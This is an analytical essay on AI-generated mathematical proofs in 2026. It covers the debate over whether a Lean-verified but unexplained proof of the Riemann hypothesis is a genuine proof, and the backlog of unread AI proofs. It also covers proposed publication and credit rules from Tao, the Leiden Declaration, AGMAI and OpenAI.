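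They wrote the post four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement. They accept that the Lean code in such a case "secures certainty", but call the result an answer rather than a solution. They compare it to the number 42, which a computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* gives as the answer to life, the universe and everything. They concede that OpenAI supplied much more than a bare answer, including a manuscript, but thought it not yet clear that the result offered what people expect from an intelligible proof. They also quote the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, as saying that a proof matters because it "gives not only certitude, but also understanding".

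Their standard also excludes arguments that people find illuminating but that don't establish the result. De Toffoli and Duede cite Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which was intelligible but so hard to check that he began a project to formalize it. Mochizuki's papers would fail the same standard unless someone could establish the disputed step.

In their later article on the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede give a reason to include intelligibility in the definition. A proof lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check every step themselves. A mathematician who can't read the Lean code has to rely on other people and their software.

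This reason is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians who cite the classification of finite simple groups also rely on other people, and did so for twenty years before those people finished the proof. Someone who runs several proof checkers on Alpöge's code needs to trust fewer people, but does have to trust the software.

De Toffoli and Duede have a better argument, based on what mathematicians do with a proof. A derivation that nobody understands doesn't help anyone connect the theorem with existing knowledge or use its ideas elsewhere. Cohn's claim that understanding and usefulness are inseparable supports the same conclusion.

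De Toffoli and Duede's definition still has the awkward consequence that mathematicians could be certain of the Riemann hypothesis, on purely mathematical grounds, while nobody has a genuine proof of it. They can accept this because they recognise the Lean code as a logical proof. But then their view differs little from Tao's. He would say that the proof exists but is incomplete, while they would say that one kind of proof exists and the other is missing.

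### Leaving the understanding to AI

All these views assume that any understanding must be human. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, raises in passing the possibility that AI models could do the understanding instead. He expects that if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they will find many new uses for them, some practical. He calls this a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, except for anyone content to let AI models both understand the ideas and apply them.

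Aaronson doesn't recommend this, but one can make a serious case for it. People who understand a proof can answer questions about it, adapt it to new problems and recognise where it applies. If an AI system can do all of this reliably, it provides most of what other people want from an expert. Axiom extended the Riemann proof within ten days of its release, which suggests that AI systems can already do some of this.

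Aaronson also writes in his post about his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's proof so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for the basic guarantees of one central component, the model assembled them from claims scattered throughout the paper.

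Moshkovitz did not want to leave the proof to the model, however. She said there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens", and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist, using a construction she already knew. The model helped her find out what the paper claimed, but her idea for a different proof came from her own knowledge of the subject.

In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) doubts that current training methods will produce every kind of mathematical insight. These methods reward an AI system when it solves a problem, which encourages clever combinations of known moves. He contrasts this with Bernhard Riemann's lecture on the foundations of geometry, published in 1868. The lecture introduced concepts that became essential to Einstein's general theory of relativity decades later, too late for any training system to have rewarded them.

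Avigad allowed that AI might soon have such insights. He was writing in early October, when he could describe the AI solutions so far as assemblies of available techniques. Six weeks later, Claude and Alpöge replaced Stepanov's multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, which is harder to describe that way. Avigad's point about rewards still holds, but it is now less reassuring about what AI systems will be unable to do.

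Braverman argues that people cannot govern a world where machines do most of the thinking if everyone "defers blindly to automated outputs". This objection doesn't depend on the limits of AI. He wants mathematically trained people throughout industry, government and daily life as protection. His concern is a good reason for many people to be able to judge mathematical arguments, but a weaker reason for someone to understand each theorem.

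A model that understood a proof well enough to answer any question about it could presumably also teach it. People would then fail to understand the proof only if it was too hard for them or they had better things to do. Leaving the understanding to AI would be more like choosing which explanations are worth people's time than giving up on explanation.

### What people can do with the Riemann hypothesis

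A number theorist could still cite the Riemann hypothesis under any of these views. The views differ on how to describe what Alpöge released and what remains to be done.

| View | Has someone proved the Riemann hypothesis? | What is still missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal view | Yes | Nothing, since explanation is a separate task |
| Tao | Yes, but the proof is incomplete | A full explanation that mathematicians can absorb and use |
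| De Toffoli and Duede | There is a logical proof, but not a genuine one | Ideas that people can grasp and share |
| Understanding left to AI | Yes | Nothing that people have to supply |

Mathematicians seem likely to use the theorem without waiting for agreement on the other columns. According to Torres, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted on the day of the release that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, if the code passed its checks.

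A person who cites the theorem gets only what it states. Alpöge's theorems cover the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, so someone who studies a different family, the L-functions of elliptic curves, can't cite them. They need to know whether the method extends to elliptic curves and, if not, which step fails. The hypothesis also puts all the nontrivial zeros on one line but doesn't give their spacing along it. A specialist in the spacing can't learn from a citation whether chains of theta lifts reveal anything about it.

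The method may matter more than usual in this case. Most of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences for number theory already followed from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson also noted. Proving the full hypothesis therefore added fewer citable results than its fame suggests, and more of the value of Alpöge's proof lies in ideas that people had not yet extracted from it.

### The disagreement that remains

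Much of this dispute disappears if we avoid the word "proof". Everyone can agree that Alpöge's code establishes the Riemann hypothesis, that nobody could fully explain it in early December, and that people may rely on the theorem anyway. Whether to call the code a proof, an incomplete proof or a logical proof is then a choice of words. That choice doesn't change what anyone knows about prime numbers, though it can matter when a prize or a journal depends on the word.

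People also disagree about what mathematics is for, and no definition will settle that. Braverman describes some mathematicians who want human understanding, others who treat the subject more like a competitive sport, and others who care most about joy, education or applications. If AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in a way no one could explain, mathematicians who mainly wanted to know whether it is true would have their answer, but those who wanted to know why would still have most of the work ahead.

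Mathematicians discussed this in July at the Philadelphia congress, in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*. Akshay Venkatesh, of the Institute for Advanced Study, questioned whether proof is the central activity of mathematics. He thinks of his own work as closer to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said that human understanding was what mathematicians had always valued, and that new technology was forcing them to examine the proxies they had used for it.

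Thurston's 1994 paper shows that mathematicians valued the understanding a proof gives before current AI systems existed, although the profession has not always rewarded it. Braverman sees nothing wrong with changing the rewards now. If someone discovered a cheap way to make gold, he says, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts when its price collapsed. In his view, the importance of a theorem is also a human judgement, and mathematicians are entitled to revise it.

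Valuing understanding gives mathematicians a reason to reward those who explain proofs, but it doesn't by itself give them a reason to stop other people from finding answers. In October a group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release, partly on the grounds that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson replied that mathematical problems are open to anyone, and that he had seen no argument that leaving them alone would benefit the public rather than mathematicians' careers.

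On the same panel in July, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that theorems have no intrinsic value. He was most interested that people used ideas from the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture to settle the sum–product problem a week later. That problem is whether every large set of numbers must have many different sums or many different products. For example, if a pair may use the same number twice, pairs from 1, 2, 3 and 4 have only 7 different sums but 9 different products, while pairs from 1, 2, 4 and 8 have 10 sums but only 7 products. Knowing only that the unit distance conjecture was false would not have given anyone a method for this problem.

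People found that application, but an AI system might find the next one. Experience can show whether mathematics advances as quickly when only machines understand the proofs. If it advances as quickly, the case for human understanding will have to depend less on applications and more on Braverman's concern about control, or on the value people place on understanding for its own sake.

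## Unread proofs and the rules proposed for them

People can understand AI proofs only if someone has time to read them. Finding readers was seldom difficult in the past, because solutions to open problems were rare and specialists were eager to study them. Tao calls this "proof scarcity" and expects AI to replace it with "proof abundance".

Tao argues that journals, hiring criteria, prizes and the rules about priority all assume that proofs are scarce. For example, it makes sense to give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first if a second proof may be decades away. A supervisor can give a student an open problem if it will probably stay open until the student finishes. Both customs work badly if an AI system may solve the problem next week. Tao adds that some of the strain is older than AI, because the literature was already growing, major proofs were getting longer, and journals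 were short of referees' time.

### Where proofs pile up

Tao expects proofs to pile up at four points between discovery and the textbook. Some wait to be checked, as many of the dozens of AI-generated proofs on the Erdős problems website did in August. Others have been checked but still lack a readable account, as Alpöge's Lean code did on 20 November. Readable papers wait for referees, and published papers wait for someone to simplify the result and fit it into the standard theory. Most AI results of 2026 are too recent to have reached this last stage.

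Lean can check a proof that would otherwise have waited for an expert, but someone still needs to explain the proof. Faster checking can therefore increase the number of proofs waiting to be explained.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the referees in some field can read 40 papers a month and authors used to submit 40. AI then raises submissions to 100 a month. The backlog grows by 60 papers a month and reaches 720 after a year. If referees read papers in the order they arrive, a paper submitted at that point waits 18 months to be read. The table shows what two remedies would do.

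| Remedy | Papers reaching referees each month | Papers referees can read each month | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 720 |
| A filter that turns away 30 papers a month | 70 | 40 | 360 |
| Twice as many referees | 100 | 80 | 240 |
| Both | 70 | 80 | None |

Either remedy alone only slows the backlog's growth. If the surge ended after the first year and submissions fell to 35 a month, referees with no extra help would reduce the backlog by only 5 papers a month and would need 12 years to clear it.

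### OpenAI's release of 6 October

A backlog of unread proofs can appear in a day. OpenAI announced on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a model it had begun training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model.

Reports of the release give different totals. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, says the 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, so 372 is the number of problems, not papers. Quanta Magazine reports 377 results without explaining the difference. It may have counted a few families as more than one result.

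Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made some progress on about 9 per cent of them and fully solved about 6 per cent. OpenAI had reported a success rate of 45 per cent in an earlier announcement.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within two days, leaving 719. By 10 October it had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, OpenAI had formalised about 300 main results in Lean. That is 42 per cent of the manuscripts, but Leech and colleagues noted that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI acknowledged that some of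 the unformalised results could have issues and promised to fix them quickly.

More than 400 manuscripts therefore had no formal proof of their main result. A person has to read these to check them, and has to read any of the 719 to explain it. McBurnett checked all the Lean code without understanding a single proof, which shows that a proof can be checked without being understood. The best-documented explanation is of the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which experts had worked out within two weeks. There seems to be no public count of how many other proofs someone can now explain.

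About thirty experts met for two days to judge up to 50 solutions in First Proof's third batch, which is a little over one day of expert time for each. At that pace, checking 722 manuscripts would take roughly 870 days of expert time. The true figure is probably much higher, because OpenAI's papers are often long (the one on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis has 199 pages) and some depend on others. For instance, a 62-page paper on which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two more new results from the release, so anyone who wants to be sure of it has to read three papers.

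### A talk before publication

Tao suggests a rule of thumb that would keep unexplained proofs out of journals. He thinks a result should not be published unless its authors can show convincingly that they could give a "clear, expert-level talk" on it that is correct and properly credits earlier work. Verifying the proof in Lean would not exempt them, because he regards a proof that no one can explain as incomplete.

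In the illustration, suppose only 35 of the 100 new papers had an author who could give such a talk. Referees could keep up with those 35. The other 65 would still need someone to explain them, and at that rate 780 unexplained papers would accumulate in a year. Tao's rule therefore doesn't reduce the total amount of unread mathematics, but it moves the work from volunteer referees to the people who produced the proofs. If they want a publication, they will have to learn the argument or find a collaborator who can.

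To apply the rule, journals could ask for a recorded talk, since an editor cannot hold a seminar for every submission. Tao lists a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks, *Mathematical Discourse*, among the new projects he considers useful. A recording is weak evidence on its own, because an author can read out a script that an AI system wrote. Questions test understanding much better, but asking them takes an expert's time, which the rule is supposed to save. It might be practical to question authors only when a referee or editor has doubts.

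The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. On 20 November Alpöge could have given a good talk about his strategy, but he had told readers that he had little mastery of some of the theory behind it. A journal that applied Tao's rule strictly would have had to reject a verified proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics, and critics could fairly question the purpose of such a journal.

If "published" covered every kind of release, Tao's rule would have done real harm, because nobody outside Anthropic could have compiled the code, shortened it or written a guide to it until Alpöge understood it all. The rule would do little harm if it covered only journals. Anyone could download the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, so mathematicians could use the theorem while they waited for a journal paper from someone able to explain the proof.

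The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine mathematicians, makes a similar distinction in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends releasing it in the traditional way, through a preprint, a journal and talks. If nobody understands it yet, the group recommends that the AI company deposit it in a scholarly repository, with details of how the model found it, and help pay for efforts to understand it. This keeps most of the benefit of Tao's rule without hiding any results.

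Tao's rule refers to the authors, but the first person able to explain the whole Riemann proof may have had no part in finding it. That person could become a co-author or publish the explanation separately. Either way, they would need to expect some credit before spending years on a theorem already attributed to someone else.

### Credit for explaining

Tao wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and worked out what this might mean for careers. Their recommendations appear in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026).

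They recommend that departments stop placing the most value on the first proof of a result, particularly when someone could have got the proof from an AI tool with little effort. They consider it an important contribution to turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics. Job applicants could submit explanatory videos or other evidence that they can communicate with different audiences. Departments could also accept research statements that don't mention future plans, presumably because an AI system may carry out those plans before the applicant starts work.

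The Harvard group suggests a small change to citations that could matter as much. A paper using a theorem would cite whichever reference will help the reader most. At present, an author who uses the Riemann hypothesis would naturally cite Alpöge. Under the proposal, they might cite a later textbook account, whose author would gain the citations that hiring committees look at.

The group also wants departments to value the expertise people gain from their own proofs and partial results, even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. Suppose a student has spent three years on a problem that OpenAI's model solved in October. The student no longer has a new theorem, but knows more about the problem than almost anyone else and may be the best person to explain the model's solution.

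Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect a more radical change. In an essay that McBurnett describes, they predict the end of mathematics' "ownership culture", in which people compete to prove theorems and then have a lasting claim to them. They think recognition should go to exposition, teaching and synthesis, which Thurston had called "non-credit-producing". They also imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-found mathematics for human readers. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then.

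But if AI can help with distillation, credit for explaining can be abused in the same way as credit for proving. Within days of Alpöge's release, people had used AI to write hundreds of pages about his proof. Some of those pages are useful, but a committee that only counted guides would soon receive too many. It would have to judge whether an explanation helps readers, which takes longer than counting theorems. The Harvard group accepts that its proposals may add to faculty's workload for a time.

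### Automatic filters

Tao suggests that journals could use AI to screen submissions before a person sees them, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. A filter might flag a paper for inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition. He expects such filters to be controversial and does not think passing one should count as acceptance.

Software can find some of these three faults more easily than others. A program can confirm that a Lean proof compiles and matches a given statement. Finding missing attribution is harder, because someone has to recognise an idea in different words. Poor exposition is harder still to detect, and a filter for it might produce more of the polished but unhelpful writing that Tao complains about, because authors could have an AI system revise a paper until it passed.

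AGMAI asks the companies to do this work before release by having a model search the literature for related ideas and rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. The group acknowledges that current models may fall short of the usual standard, but wants the companies to try anyway. If a company does the first round of cleaning, it saves every later reader some time, while a journal's filter saves time only for its own referees.

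### The Leiden Declaration

Tao calls the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) an "excellent starting point" for rules of this kind. It grew out of a September 2025 conference in Leiden, the Netherlands, attended by about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group drafted it over eight months, with comments from the wider community, and it was published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

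The declaration makes 23 recommendations to mathematicians, their organisations and funders, and policymakers. It also calls on companies that work with mathematicians to respect the same standards. Several recommendations would make unread proofs easier to deal with. Authors should disclose the tools they used, which would let a referee start with the central argument if a model wrote it. They should also provide formal proofs where feasible, give precise references, and actively look for the sources of ideas that an AI system has failed to credit.

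The working group also insists that credit and responsibility belong to people, not automated systems. A paper's human authors remain responsible for its correctness, the adequacy of its arguments and its citations. Press releases and blog posts may support a result but cannot replace peer review.

The working group's standard for understanding is looser than Tao's. The group asks organisations to set standards for automated results, and says these "might include" human descriptions of the central arguments. An author could meet that standard with a good summary of the proof's strategy and a Lean certificate for the details. Alpöge could probably have met it in November, although he could not have answered questions about every part of his proof.

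### The medallists' declaration

The declaration by 25 Fields medallists came out of a week of discussion among the signatories and appeared on 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Tao regretted that they had no time to consult others, as the Leiden group had done, but he thought the situation was too urgent to wait. The signatories have invited other people to sign.

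They object to the companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, rushed announcements leave no time to write up the result properly, isolate the new ideas or cite the people whose work made a solution possible. They warn that mass-producing "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground". They also point out that supervisors often choose a problem to develop a student's skills, which an AI solution does not do.

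The medallists propose no specific rules. They write that mathematics will have to adapt in several ways and that much depends on the people who control the technology. Their declaration is therefore less useful to an editor than the Leiden one, but it had a quicker effect on OpenAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Martin Hairer (2026) explains that OpenAI's response to the declaration prompted the advisory group.

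According to AGMAI's website, OpenAI first approached some of the group's future members about setting up an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement. The members receive no pay from AI companies and have no power over them. They include Hairer, who signed the medallists' declaration, and Timothy Gowers, who declined to. More than 600 people answered the group's request for views on how companies should release results. The group says a "clear plurality" supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than a majority, and people with strong opinions were probably the most likely to reply.

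### How OpenAI defends its releases

OpenAI had already faced the question of authorship in August, when it announced solutions to ten open problems. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company expressed respect for the signers of the Leiden Declaration but argued that naming a human author for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean. The company took responsibility for their correctness and hoped that mathematicians would bring the ideas "to life".

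OpenAI was honest about who did the work, but Collas points out that the manuscripts named nobody a reader could write to. He thinks OpenAI followed the wording of the Leiden standard but not its purpose, which is to give other mathematicians a person to work with. Such a paper would also fail Tao's rule, because it has no author to give the talk. OpenAI could have stated that the model found the proof and still named an employee or outside expert to answer questions about it.

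Collas also objects to who has to do the work. He argues that taking responsibility for correctness is easy now that a machine can check a proof. Reading the proof, repairing it, relating it to other work and teaching it takes more effort, and he says OpenAI left this to researchers who were not paid for it.

By October OpenAI had AGMAI's recommendations of 29 September, and it wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on them. It followed some of the recommendations more closely than others.

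| What AGMAI asked companies to do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Continued, and defended the practice |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published prompts and summaries for ten proofs, and an average computing time for the release |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems |
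| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Put about 300 main results into Lean, and promised more |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking at alternatives |
| Improve citations and exposition before release | Promised further improvements in future releases |
| Support the work of understanding the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

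OpenAI said it tests private models because it wants to give scientists better tools and has to evaluate its models on mathematics to develop them. It also said it was working to release the model responsibly. Meanwhile, AGMAI worries about a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else. Mathematicians outside OpenAI cannot ask the model that wrote the October proofs to explain them.

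OpenAI's reason justifies testing, but not necessarily on 4,000 open problems. First Proof's problems are unpublished but already solved, so a company can test a model on them without using up a question that someone is working on. But GPT-6 Astra could already solve most of the latest batch, and a company that wants to know whether its model can go beyond what people have done will eventually need unsolved problems.

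The Association for Human Mathematics took a harder line than AGMAI when it condemned the October release, partly because mathematicians had not asked for the work. Scott Aaronson's reply, that anyone may work on an open problem, is difficult to answer. AGMAI's position avoids that difficulty. It asks companies not to run such tests, but if they have significant results anyway, to release them responsibly as soon as possible. That seems right, because keeping a solution secret would leave students and researchers working on a problem without knowing it was already solved.

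### What has changed so far

The clearest change is in funding. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are partners in the effort, which will fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, and that the total includes resources as well as money. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's share as a response to the criticism.

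This partly answers Collas's objection about cost. It also fits AGMAI's recommendation that existing nonprofit institutions, not the companies, should decide which work to support. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for each October result cost between $100 and $1,000. Even if all 4,000 attempts had cost $1,000 each, the total would be $4 million, which is less than OpenAI's pledge. That total excludes the cost of training the model and the extra computing that a few results needed, but understanding such proofs may well cost more than generating them.

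Universities have recommendations but few new rules. The Harvard group encouraged departments to adopt what they could at once, including its suggestions about hiring, and to begin longer discussions about the rest. It also recommended that authors collectively understand their papers in detail, unless they have clearly divided the roles as laboratory scientists do, and said that neither formal proofs nor AI checks replace this responsibility. This recommendation is close to Tao's rule but allows for large projects in which no single person could give the whole talk.

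Journals have mainly addressed disclosure. According to the Leiden Declaration, many journals and publishers already had guidelines by June on reporting the use of AI tools. None appears to have adopted Tao's rule about talks. The Harvard group also left the matter unsettled, listing mathematical publication as a possible topic for a future summit.
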